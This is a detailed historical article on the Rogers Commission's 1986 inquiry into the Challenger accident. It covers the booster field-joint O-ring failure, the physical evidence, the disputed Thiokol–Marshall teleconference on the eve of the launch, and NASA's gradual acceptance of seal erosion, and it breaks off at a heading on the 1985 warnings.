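# The Rogers Commission and Its 1986 Report on the Challenger Accident

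## The accident, the commission and the physical evidence

The Rogers Commission was the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Its usual name comes from its chairman, William P. Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its report was dated 6 June 1986 and reached President Ronald Reagan on 9 June. The commission traced the accident to a failed seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, called the decision to launch flawed, and made nine recommendations to NASA, the US space agency.

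According to the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Challenger lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:38 a.m. The air near the launch pad was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier shuttle launch. For 73 seconds neither the crew nor the flight controllers had any sign of trouble, but hot gas leaking from the right-hand booster was burning into the External Tank, which fed the shuttle's main engines. The tank collapsed, its hydrogen and oxygen burned in a fireball, and aerodynamic forces tore apart the Orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. All seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who was to give lessons from orbit.

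### The joint and its seals

Two solid rocket boosters supplied about 80 percent of the shuttle's thrust at lift-off and burned for about two minutes. Morton Thiokol made their motors at its Wasatch plant in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each motor case was a steel tube about 12 feet across and almost 116 feet long. Thiokol sent it to Florida by rail in four segments already filled with propellant, and crews at Kennedy stacked the segments upright. The joints they assembled there are called field joints. At each one, a rim (the tang) on the upper segment slid into a slot (the clevis) on the lower segment, and 177 steel pins held the two together.

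Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, lay in grooves in the joint to keep the burning gas inside. Each was just over a quarter of an inch thick and ran about 37 feet around the rocket's full circumference.

The designers meant pressure from the motor's combustion gas to seal the joint. When the motor ignited, the gas would push on putty packed between the segments' insulation. The putty would compress the air ahead of it, and the air would force the primary O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary O-ring failed, the secondary was meant to seal in the same way.

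The O-rings had to seal quickly because the gas pressure that seated them also widened the gap they had to fill. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, explains why in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (1988). The joint was about three times as thick as the wall of the case, so under pressure the wall bowed outward but the joint did not, and this pulled the tang and clevis apart. Engineers called this joint rotation. The gap grew by up to 0.029 inches at the primary O-ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary. It opened fastest between 200 and 300 milliseconds after ignition and stopped opening by 600. Ideally, the gas would seat the ring within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds. If the ring seated late, hot gas could get past it (blow-by) and burn the rubber away (erosion). Feynman points out that in most machines an O-ring sits in a gap of constant size,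 whereas these rings had to expand as the gap widened.

### How NASA cleared a shuttle to fly

NASA made launch decisions at four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were Level IV. Project managers at the NASA centres were Level III, and those for the boosters were at Marshall. The programme manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston was Level II, and the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at headquarters in Washington, was Level I.

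Before every mission, a Flight Readiness Review moved up this chain. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was fit to fly, the project managers reviewed it, the programme manager gathered their endorsements, and the associate administrator chaired a final conference about two weeks before launch. Challenger's conference took place on 15 January, and nobody there discussed the booster joints. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch, and its senior officials expected people to come forward with any late problem.

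NASA classified a part as Criticality 1 if it had no backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A part that posed the same danger but had a backup was Criticality 1R. In December 1982, Marshall changed the field joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1 because it had accepted that the secondary O-ring stopped working as a backup once the joint had rotated.

NASA could also impose a launch constraint, which barred flights until someone dealt with a stated problem, but a waiver could lift it for a single flight. In July 1985, NASA placed a constraint on the boosters because of seal damage. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for each of the six shuttle flights before Challenger's last.

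### The commission and its methods

Reagan created the commission by Executive Order 12546 on 3 February 1986. The order required it to establish the probable cause or causes of the accident and to recommend corrective or other action. Its members took their oaths on 6 February and had 120 days to finish their work. They interpreted the second task broadly and included hazards that had no bearing on this accident, such as the Orbiter's brakes, but they did not review NASA's budget.

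The commission had thirteen members. Rogers, a lawyer, had been attorney general before he was secretary of state. He cared strongly about orderly procedure and worried about leaks to the press. Neil Armstrong, the vice chairman, had commanded the first Moon landing. Sally Ride, a physicist and the first American woman in space, was still an active astronaut and was therefore investigating her own employer. Major General Donald Kutyna, who ran space systems for the Air Force, used the example of a Titan missile to explain to his colleagues how a methodical accident inquiry works. Feynman, a Nobel laureate from the California Institute of Technology, had no tie to NASA, the military or the aerospace industry, and he thought this left him freer to speak than anyone else on the panel. The other eight included a Boeing executive, the former editor of an aviation magazine and the test pilot Chuck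 Yeager. Alton Keel, an official from the White House budget office, became executive director on 10 February and recruited 15 investigators.

The members at first expected to supervise an inquiry that NASA would carry out. Feynman recalled being dismayed when Armstrong said the commission would do no detailed investigative work, because he thought detailed work was the only kind he was good at. That plan lasted about a week. In closed session on 10 February, the members began to hear about the joint's troubled history and a teleconference on the eve of the launch in which Thiokol had at first advised against flying. On 15 February Rogers announced that the decision process "may have been flawed". He had also asked NASA to keep the people involved in that process off its investigating teams. The commission then split into four panels, for accident analysis, development and production, pre-launch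 activities, and mission planning and operations. Kutyna chaired the accident panel.

During the four-month inquiry, Commission staff interviewed more than 160 people. These interviews and over 35 panel sessions produced almost 12,000 pages of transcript, and the hearings added another 2,800. A computer database built for the inquiry held almost 6,300 documents.

NASA did much of the technical work. More than 1,300 of its employees took part, along with over 3,100 people from its contractors and 1,600 from other government agencies. The five volumes that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) published include six reports by NASA teams as appendices. NASA and the manufacturer, Thiokol, had an obvious interest in the results of the tests they ran on their own hardware. The commission's main safeguard was a group of outside observers from the Air Force's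 rocket laboratory, the National Transportation Safety Board and other bodies, who checked and interpreted those tests. This was a weaker check than having an independent laboratory repeat the work. Still, the results went against both organisations, and the film and the wreckage had independently pointed to the joint.

### Smoke, flame and fragments

The earliest evidence is film of a puff of grey smoke spurting from the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition, near the aft field joint, the lowest of the booster's three. The two cameras that would have recorded the exact spot were not working, so analysts used computer graphics and film from other cameras to place the source between 270 and 315 degrees round the casing, on the side facing the External Tank. Eight more puffs, each blacker than the last, appeared within 2.5 seconds of ignition. Their colour and density suggested that grease,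 insulation and rubber were burning. Investigators found no similar smoke in the launch films of earlier missions.

The rhythm of the puffs was a further clue. After release from the pad, a shuttle stack sways about three times per second, which flexes the joints. The commission's formal findings give the same rate for the puffs, but its narrative chapter gives about four per second. Eight puffs in 1.66 seconds fit the higher figure better, so the puffs match the swaying less closely than the findings suggest.

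The smoke then stopped, and for about 55 seconds the cameras recorded nothing unusual at the joint. At 58.788 seconds a small flame appeared on enhanced film, at about 305 degrees. Half a second later it was a steady plume, and at about 60 seconds telemetry showed the pressure in the right booster falling below that in the left, consistent with a growing leak. The airflow bent the plume onto the External Tank. At 64.66 seconds the plume's shape and colour changed abruptly as it mixed with hydrogen escaping from the tank. At about 72 seconds the lower strut between the booster and the tank gave way, the booster swung round its upper attachment, and the tank failed a second later.

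Salvage crews searched the sea bed off Florida, in water between 100 and 1,200 feet deep, with a remotely controlled submarine. They brought up pieces from both sides of the joint. The piece from above it had a hole about 27 inches wide, centred on 307 degrees, and the piece from below had a matching burned edge from 291 to 318 degrees. Gas flowing outward had bevelled the steel at the sides of the hole. Grooves on either side began at the positions of the O-rings, a sign that the rings were still holding elsewhere round the joint late in the flight. The leak's position on film matches its position in the wreckage to within a few degrees, and the telemetry independently confirms that the right booster was losing pressure. This agreement is the strongest part of the commission's case. However, nobody recovered the struts that joined the right booster to the tank, and no part of the clevis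 survived in the burned area. The wreckage is therefore much better evidence of where the leak was than of how it began.

The commission also worked through everything else that could have destroyed the vehicle:

- **External Tank.** Most of its emergency destruct charges turned up unexploded. A hydrogen leak at lift-off would have caught fire at once and produced dense black smoke and open flames for as long as it burned, which no camera recorded.
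- **Main engines.** Divers recovered all three. Technicians rinsed, dried and read the memory of two engine computers after weeks in salt water, and the data fitted engines that ran normally until their fuel supply failed.
- **Orbiter and cargo.** The breaks in the recovered structure came from overload, with no trace of an internal explosion. The rocket motors attached to the satellite in the cargo bay had not fired.
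- **Booster propellant.** A crack could explain why pressure in the right booster ran slightly high just after lift-off, but a crack would have kept it high for about 60 seconds, and it was back to normal within 24.
- **Booster wall.** A hole of more than an inch in the steel would have burst the whole case within milliseconds.

The commission found no evidence of sabotage. Structural loads on the failed joint at lift-off were 13.8 million pounds, below the design limit of 17.2 million.

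### Why the commission did not blame the cold alone

That left the question of why the seal failed on this flight after 24 successful ones. Cold was an obvious possible cause. The commission estimated that the joint was at 28°F, plus or minus 5, near the point where it failed, while the sunlit side of the same booster was near 50°F. Testers compressed O-rings for two hours, released them and measured their recovery during the first second. The rubber sprang back five times as readily at 75°F as at 30°F.

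The same measurements showed that even at moderate temperatures, the rubber could not spring back fast enough to keep up with the opening gap. The joint also needed gas pressure to get behind the ring early, and several things besides cold could prevent that.

One was a tight fit. The two segments had grown slightly with earlier use, and the average gap between tang and clevis came to only 0.004 inches. One might expect a snug joint to be a safe one. In a gap that small, though, the O-ring is squashed against all three walls of its groove, and the gas has no space in which to get behind it and push. Tests on small rigs that imitated the opening joint bore this out:

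| Initial gap | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.004 inches | No seal at 25°F, marginal at 40 to 50°F, consistent sealing without blow-by only from 55°F |
| 0.010 inches | Sealed at 25°F in four tests, with slight blow-by |
| 0.020 inches | Sealed in most tests even at 25°F |

So a cold joint usually sealed if its fit was looser, but a tight joint was unreliable even well above freezing. The putty was another hazard because it could hold back the gas until after the gap had opened. It delayed the pressure by 530 milliseconds in one test at 75 degrees and by 1.9 seconds in tests at 20 degrees. Rain may also have contributed. About seven inches fell on Challenger during its 38 days on the pad, and crews had found water in the joints of an earlier shuttle after less rain. If water in the joint froze, the ice could unseat the secondary O-ring. A strut attached near the 310-degree position on the casing's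 circumference also pulled on the casing and widened the gap there by a further 10 to 20 percent.

The hardware had left the factory within specification, and crews had assembled the booster by approved procedures. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reasoned that a seal able to fail under those conditions was badly designed. It attributed the accident to "a faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", which it listed as temperature, physical dimensions, materials, reuse, processing and the joint's response to moving loads. The wording mattered because NASA could have kept the joint and set a minimum launch temperature if the commission had blamed only the cold.

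The tests had limits, most of which the commission itself stated. The rigs were much smaller than a booster, kept the gap uniform all the way round, and left out the pull of the struts. Work on metal slivers, which assembly might have scraped into the joint, was unfinished. More seriously, other joints on the two boosters had similar combinations of tight fit and cold, and nobody knows whether they were damaged. The failed spot was at a disadvantage because it lay near the coldest point of the joint, near the strut, and near one of the two places where the fit had been tightest during assembly seven weeks earlier, though it is uncertain whether that tightness lasted until launch. The evidence shows convincingly that such a joint could fail that morning, but it is weaker on why this one failed and the other five apparently did not.

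The interval between the smoke and the flame, when no leak was visible, is also unexplained. A small leak may have continued unseen, or aluminium oxide and other debris from the burning propellant may have plugged the gap until steering movements and high winds shook the plug loose. Challenger ran into strong wind shear from about 37 seconds, and the boosters' steering worked harder than on any previous flight, which is consistent with either explanation. Feynman, after seeing the pictures at Kennedy, wrote as though the leak had certainly plugged itself for a time. The commission as a whole left both possibilities open. That seems correct, because the pressure in the right booster gave no sign of a leak before 60 seconds and could not have revealed a very small one.

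### The glass of ice water

The best-remembered moment of the inquiry came on 11 February, before most of this testing had begun. Feynman had asked NASA how the rubber behaved in the cold. NASA's answer, which came in a stack of covering memos, described how the rubber recovered over hours, but he wanted to know how it behaved over fractions of a second. At dinner on the evening the answer arrived, he noticed a glass of ice water on his table and realised he could test the rubber himself.

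NASA guarded its spare O-ring material closely, but a model of the field joint that officials passed round at the hearings contained two real pieces, each about an inch and a half long. On the morning of the public hearing, Feynman bought tools at a hardware shop, borrowed small clamps from NASA's medical office, and tried the experiment in private, which he later called cheating. At the hearing he took the rubber out of the model, squeezed it in a clamp and put it in ice water. Kutyna, sitting next to him, told him when to speak. Feynman then released the clamp and said that the rubber had not sprung back for several seconds.

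The demonstration was a sound test of the material. The water was at about 32 degrees, close to the estimated temperature of the joint, and a delay of seconds is very long for a seal that must work within a fraction of a second. But it involved no hot gas, putty or moving gap, so it could not show whether gas pressure would have seated a stiff ring anyway, which later tests found to depend heavily on the fit. It also could not show what had happened in one particular joint. Feynman claimed no more than he had shown, writing that the cold was "very likely a partial cause". The demonstration's larger effect was on the public, who could now follow an argument about rubber that engineers had been having for some time.

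Feynman readily credited Kutyna with the idea. In Feynman's account, Kutyna telephoned on Sunday 9 February, said he had been working on his carburettor, and asked what cold does to rubber seals. Feynman immediately saw why the question mattered.

Kutyna later said that Sally Ride had given him the information about the O-rings. In an interview with the magazine *Popular Mechanics*, reproduced in *Who Discovered Why The Challenger Exploded?*, he described walking beside her when she opened her notebook and, still looking straight ahead, handed him a sheet of paper. "Didn't say a single word," he recalled. The sheet was a NASA document that listed temperature in one column and O-ring resilience in the other. "It shows that they get stiff when it gets cold," he said. Kutyna believed that Ride trusted him not to expose her or the people at NASA who had given it to her, who might have lost their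 jobs. By this account, he used the carburettor to pass on the information without revealing where it came from.

The story is plausible and fits Ride's awkward position as a NASA employee, but it relies on what Kutyna remembered and chose to tell much later. Feynman's 1988 account does not mention Ride's sheet, and the retellings differ. In Literary Hub's *How Legendary Physicist Richard Feynman Helped Crack the Case*, Kutyna calls to invite Feynman to dinner, secretly intending to give him the hint. That version also says NASA kept the document from the commission, which goes beyond Kutyna's quoted words.

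The physical evidence does not depend on who told whom about the cold. The day before Feynman's demonstration with a glass of ice water, Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager with direct knowledge of the matter, told the commission in closed session that his company's engineers had been worried about the cold the night before the launch.

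## Testimony about the launch decision

McDonald's disclosure opened a second line of inquiry, into why NASA had launched after an engineering objection. The commission could use film and wreckage to locate the leak, but not to answer this question. Nobody had taped the teleconference, so the commission had to reconstruct it from a few documents and the memories of people with a stake in the findings.

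### How the commission learned of the teleconference

The commission met in closed session on 10 February, after a weekend of bad publicity about internal NASA memos on the seals, which the New York Times had obtained. Rogers did not want the newspapers to surprise the commission again. According to the transcript published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), he told NASA's officials that the inquiry was not adversarial and that he hoped they would volunteer what they knew.

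Ride asked whether NASA had any internal correspondence about how the O-rings worked. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, passed this on to Mulloy as a question about low temperatures, and Mulloy mentioned some test results. William Lucas, Marshall's director, then reminded Mulloy of a discussion with Thiokol before the launch. Mulloy described a call on the evening of 27 January in which Thiokol had pointed out that no O-ring had flown below 53°F. He said that afterwards "we all concluded that there was no problem", and added that a colleague had mentioned the call at the commission's first hearing. He did not say that Thiokol had advised against launching.

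Later in the session Mulloy told the chairman that McDonald wanted to make a point, and McDonald said that Thiokol had recommended not launching below 53 degrees. Rogers asked him to "stand up again and say that a little louder". McDonald said that Thiokol had then changed its recommendation, but that he had been in Florida while his colleagues in Utah reconsidered, and he did not know who had made the final decision. Rogers pointed out that this part of his evidence was hearsay and that the commission needed to hear from the people who had decided.

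The public learned none of this at the open session the next morning, 11 February. Rogers called NASA "very forthcoming" and postponed testimony from Thiokol, probably until the following week (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986).

The commission heard Thiokol on 14 February, in a closed session at Kennedy. Rogers first said the meeting was too informal for oaths, then changed his mind and swore in nine Thiokol witnesses. According to the transcript (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), the members tried to find out what evidence existed. Mulloy told them that NASA did not normally record such calls, but that he had written up notes. Commission member Eugene Covert suggested collecting everyone's notes to "see if they all attended the same meeting". Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, conceded that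 the company had never tested the joint below 47°F. It had relied on a military specification for the rubber, which covered temperatures from −30 to 500°F.

After that testimony the members met alone. The next day Rogers issued a statement that the decision process may have been flawed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the statement gave the view of the whole commission. The request to keep launch decision-makers out of NASA's own inquiry affected Moore, the Level I official for the launch, who had been chairing that inquiry.

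News of the dispute spread before the public hearings, sometimes inaccurately. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* dated the disclosure to the session of 14 February, but it had happened four days earlier. Two Thiokol engineers who feared for their jobs also spoke anonymously to radio reporters. New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported that their accounts, given in separate interviews, matched in almost every detail.

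Public hearings followed in Washington from 25 to 27 February. McDonald testified first, and Jerry Mason, the senior vice president in charge of Thiokol's Wasatch operations, testified second at the company's request. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Keel told the hearing that every witness had received the commission's chronology in advance. Sharing the chronology kept the hearings orderly but also showed each witness the version of events that earlier testimony had produced. When staff investigators later questioned the participants individually, most already knew what the others had said.

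### 27 January by the clock

The report's fifth chapter contains the fullest reconstruction of the launch decision, with long extracts from the testimony alongside a timetable. All times here are Eastern.

At 12:36 p.m. NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and aimed for 9:38 the next morning. About half an hour later Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the cold. His question began the chain of events that led to Thiokol's objection. At 2:00 the Mission Management Team discussed a forecast of temperatures in the low twenties for about 11 hours. Its members worried about water pipes and drains on the pad, and nobody mentioned the O-rings.

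In Utah, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol called the engineers together at about 2:30. He later told investigators that they were adamant, because the temperature would be far below anything in their data. McDonald (1986) recorded in *Notes from January 27, 1986* that Ebeling then telephoned him in Florida in the late afternoon. McDonald passed back a forecast of 22°F around dawn and 26°F at launch time. He also asked that Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, take charge so that engineers, not programme managers, would make the decision.

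The first conference call began at 5:45. Stanley Reinartz, who headed Marshall's shuttle projects office and was Mulloy's superior, took part with his deputy, Judson Lovingood. According to the chronology, Thiokol thought the launch should be delayed until noon or the afternoon. The participants agreed to talk again once Thiokol had sent its data. At about 6:30 Lovingood telephoned Reinartz to say that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. Reinartz did not warn Aldrich. At about 7:00 he and Mulloy told Lucas of Thiokol's concern in his motel room.

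The second call began at 8:45, half an hour late because the charts were still arriving by fax. The commission listed 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would slow the O-rings. Thiokol's bench tests made him confident that a ring could stay in contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. He feared that a cold ring would still be moving into place between 170 and 330 milliseconds, when a seal was much less likely. He compared seating a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He also described finding jet-black grease between the two O-rings on the boosters from the January 1985 flight, the coldest until then. Boisjoly later wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that the memory of inspecting that hardware motivated him that day.

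When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a primary O-ring on a flight at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that much more soot had got past on the cold flight.

Lund then presented the conclusion not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. That figure was Thiokol's estimate of the rings' temperature on the January 1985 flight, not a measured point of failure. Thiokol expected the rings to be between 26 and 29°F the next morning. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launch against the engineers' advice.

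Mulloy disputed the reasoning. He accepted that the primary ring might seat slowly, but he argued that gas leaking past it would push the secondary ring into place before the joint rotated, so one ring would still hold. When he defended this on 14 February, Ride asked whether NASA's own list of critical parts said that the secondary ring could not be relied on. Mulloy agreed that it did, but maintained that the ring would seal during the first moments after ignition. His position was coherent, but it depended on gas reaching the secondary ring before the joint rotated, and the engineers objected that cold might delay this too long.

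George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not recommend launching against it. At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer with his colleagues.

The caucus lasted half an hour. Boisjoly testified that Mason opened it by saying a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against reversing the recommendation. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried again with photographs. Mason then asked Lund, in Boisjoly's words, "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the final decision without the engineers.

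Mason testified that one new point had influenced them, which was that Thiokol had cut pieces as deep as an eighth of an inch out of O-rings and the rings had still sealed. This was relevant to how much erosion a ring could survive, but it did not show how quickly a cold ring would seat, which was Boisjoly's question.

Meanwhile McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He understood the motor's lower temperature limit to be 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading "asinine", since so much propellant would hardly cool even after hours of extreme cold. He added that he would not want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. This remark comes during the caucus in the commission's narrative but after the call in its timetable.

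At 11:00 Kilminster returned to the line and read a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, and at 11:45 Kilminster sent a signed fax. In it he conceded most of the engineers' technical argument: the rings would be colder and harder, they would take longer to seat, and more gas might pass the primary ring. But he cited a threefold margin on erosion, expected the secondary ring to seal, and concluded that the boosters would not differ significantly from those of January 1985. The fax listed the new rings as 20 degrees colder than the earlier ones, a figure Kilminster later corrected to 25.

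After the call, McDonald gave the Marshall managers three reasons to postpone: the seals, the ice on the pad, and the high seas that were driving the booster recovery ships towards shore. At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and, briefly, the ice, but did not tell him about the seals. At about 5:00 a.m. Mulloy told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled, and showed him the fax. Lucas ran Marshall but was not in the chain for launch decisions. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of Kennedy all later told Rogers that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

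Mulloy defended his silence by saying that the seals were a Level III matter, that Level III had resolved it, and that no formal launch criterion covered the joint's temperature. Kutyna told him that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

### Where the witnesses disagreed

Lovingood understood from the 5:45 call that Thiokol was recommending a delay. Reinartz testified that he heard only questions that needed looking into, though he conceded that a delay was possible. This difference matters less because, by Lovingood's account, he told Reinartz within the hour how serious the matter might become. Reinartz also acknowledged that it was his own decision not to take the matter to Level II.

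The most quoted remark of the night was Mulloy's, which he had read many times as: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He did not deny using some of those words. He explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that a 53-degree limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. He could not remember when he had made the remark, and believed that only people at Kennedy had heard it. If so, it cannot have swayed the managers in Utah. When an investigator asked Mason about it, he said that such comments made little difference to him, but did not make clear whether he had heard this one. Even by Mulloy's own explanation, though, he was considering the schedule while judging a safety limit.

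Boisjoly and Hardy gave different accounts of the tone. Boisjoly felt that Marshall's comments had put Thiokol under pressure. Hardy remembered penetrating questions like those in many earlier reviews, and said that nobody had been kept from speaking. Both may have been honest, since a senior official at the customer can regard hard questioning as routine while the contractor's staff take it as a demand for a different answer. Lund, who had dealt with Marshall for years, testified that he had never heard such comments from its people before.

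McDonald had said on 10 February that NASA "directed" Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy denied it, and the evidence supports him on this narrow point, since Lund, Hardy and Mulloy all remembered Kilminster asking for the caucus. Mulloy and Hardy also recalled that just before the caucus McDonald urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring was in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching. The remark seems inconsistent with McDonald's arguments for delay minutes later, although he may have wanted Kilminster to consider the point without accepting it himself.

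After the hearings, Mulloy said in the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* that none of NASA's engineers had known how worried Thiokol's engineers were. This is credible for the engineers in Alabama, who could not hear the caucus and then heard no dissent when Reinartz asked for it. It is much less convincing as a defence of Mulloy, because McDonald had been arguing with him in person.

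All these witnesses testified after seven people had died, and nearly all had a reputation, a job or an employer to protect. The engineers had reason to remember their warnings as clearer than they had been, and the managers as vaguer. Such testimony is most reliable where opponents agree or a document supports it. By that test, the 53-degree advice, the reversal and the failure to tell Aldrich are well established. Admissions against the speaker's own interest also deserve weight, such as Boisjoly's that he could not quantify his concern. Motives are harder to establish, and so is what anyone would have done with better information. A month after the accident, when he could hardly have answered otherwise, Lucas said he was certain he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

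### Having to prove that the seal would fail

Lund's testimony of 25 February explains the reversal better than any of the disputed remarks do. Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund replied that in earlier dealings with Marshall, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The managers looked for proof that the motor would not work and could not find any. Lund said he should have noticed the change at the time but did not until several days later.

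The change in the burden of proof decided the outcome because there was little evidence on either side. Thiokol had no test of a full-size joint at the expected temperature, and its second recommendation called the temperature data inconclusive. Under the usual rule, the contractor had to show that a launch was safe, so this uncertainty would have been an argument against flying. It counted in favour of launching once Thiokol was expected to show that the launch was unsafe.

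Feynman pursued the point with Boisjoly, asking whether he had been trying to prove that the seal would fail. Boisjoly said yes. Feynman answered that no such proof was possible, because five of the six field joints held in the cold that day. The engineers could properly claim only that cold raised the chance of failure by an unknown amount, which was roughly what Boisjoly had told the teleconference.

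### The warning about ice

A similar reversal took place on the morning of the launch. Crews had left water running on the pad to keep the pipes from freezing, and thick ice had formed on the service tower. Rockwell, which built the Orbiter, feared that falling ice might strike its heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. One of them recalled saying at the 9:00 meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered hearing of a small risk that nobody could quantify, but no request to stop the launch. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the Orbiter, and he decided to proceed.

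The Commission judged Rockwell's position on launching with ice on the pad ambiguous, and did not find that NASA had overridden a recommendation from Rockwell against launching. It still called the decision to launch questionable, because NASA again seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe rather than proof that it was safe. It also found that the ice did not cause the accident.

### The findings on the decision

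The first of the commission's four findings about the handling of the seals was that the decision process was seriously flawed. A well-run system would have flagged the growing doubts about the joint, and the launch might then not have taken place when it did. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the commission was more confident, calling a launch that day "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The ice is a reason to prefer the more cautious wording, because the contractor Rockwell's worry about it did reach Level II and the countdown still continued. However, Thiokol's first recommendation was much plainer than Rockwell's, and Aldrich would have found it harder to read as consent.

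The second finding concerned launch constraints, which Mulloy had repeatedly waived, apparently at the expense of safety. No rule required every level of management to consider them. In its third finding, the commission said it was troubled by an apparent tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. Reinartz's and Mulloy's testimony about the night of 27 January strongly supports this finding.

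The fourth conclusion, the harshest, was that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers "to accommodate a major customer". The testimony supports the claims about Marshall's urging and the engineers' views, if urging means forceful argument and not an order. The motive is an inference. Mason said that Marshall's comments had not much affected his thinking, and Lund described confusion about who had to prove what, not a wish to please. But all that had changed since Lund presented his chart was that the managers had learned how strongly Marshall disagreed. They had gained no new evidence on how fast a cold ring would seat.

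## Flight records, risk estimates and the dispute over who knew

On 27 January Marshall's managers were defending a view of the joint that they and Thiokol had reached over more than eight years. Surviving memos, review charts and problem reports record most of the steps. Their advantage over the testimony is that their writers did not know an accident was coming.

### How erosion became acceptable

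The first warning came in September 1977, when Thiokol pressurized a motor case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The tang and clevis bent apart, though Thiokol had expected them to bend together and squeeze the O-rings. According to Dunar and Waring's *The Challenger Accident* (1999), a chapter of Marshall's official history, the rings leaked only towards the end of 20 pressure cycles, and Thiokol blamed the repeated cycles, not the design.

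Some of Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for his superior, John Miller, to sign. In the second, in January 1979, Ray called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and pointed out that the secondary ring could lift clear of the metal. A month later he visited two O-ring manufacturers and heard that the ring was working beyond its intended design. The Rogers Commission found no reply to Miller's memos, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

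Marshall's managers had some reason to side with the contractor, because seven full-size motors had fired on the test stand without a leak. But these tests were less demanding on the joint than a launch, since the motors lay on their sides and workers crawled in beforehand to pack extra putty into any gaps. In 1980 a review committee asked for full-scale firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough.

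NASA first classified the joint as 1R, although according to the same entry nobody could verify that the secondary ring would work once pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. NASA changed the classification to Criticality 1 in December 1982, which removed the contradiction but had little practical effect. Since programme rules required a backup, the joint now needed an exemption, which Level II approved. L. Michael Weeks, a deputy to the associate administrator, signed it for Level I in March 1983. He later told the commission that people had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". Many managers still believed that the secondary ring would work unless a joint's dimensions were unusually bad, and some documents still listed the joint as 1R after the accident.

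On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion found in any field joint before Challenger's last flight. Marshall did not raise the erosion at the next Level I review. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Level I approved the next flight on that basis, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", although the original design had allowed for none.

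Mulloy told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint with a later test result of 0.125 inches. Keel, the commission's executive director, pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on the gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5 percent.

NASA's own leak checks caused some of the O-ring damage. After stacking a booster, crews tested each joint by pumping gas between its two O-rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the gas back and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which directed hot gas at the ring at ignition. The effect was clearest in the nozzle joint, where the nozzle met the lowest part of the motor. Damage there rose from 12 percent of flights at 50 pounds to 56 percent at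 100 and 88 percent at 200. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol understood the connection but considered an unchecked ring the greater danger. The commission wrote that over half the flights after the increase had field joint damage, but its own table shows damage on six of those fifteen flights, compared with one of the first nine.

### The warnings of 1985

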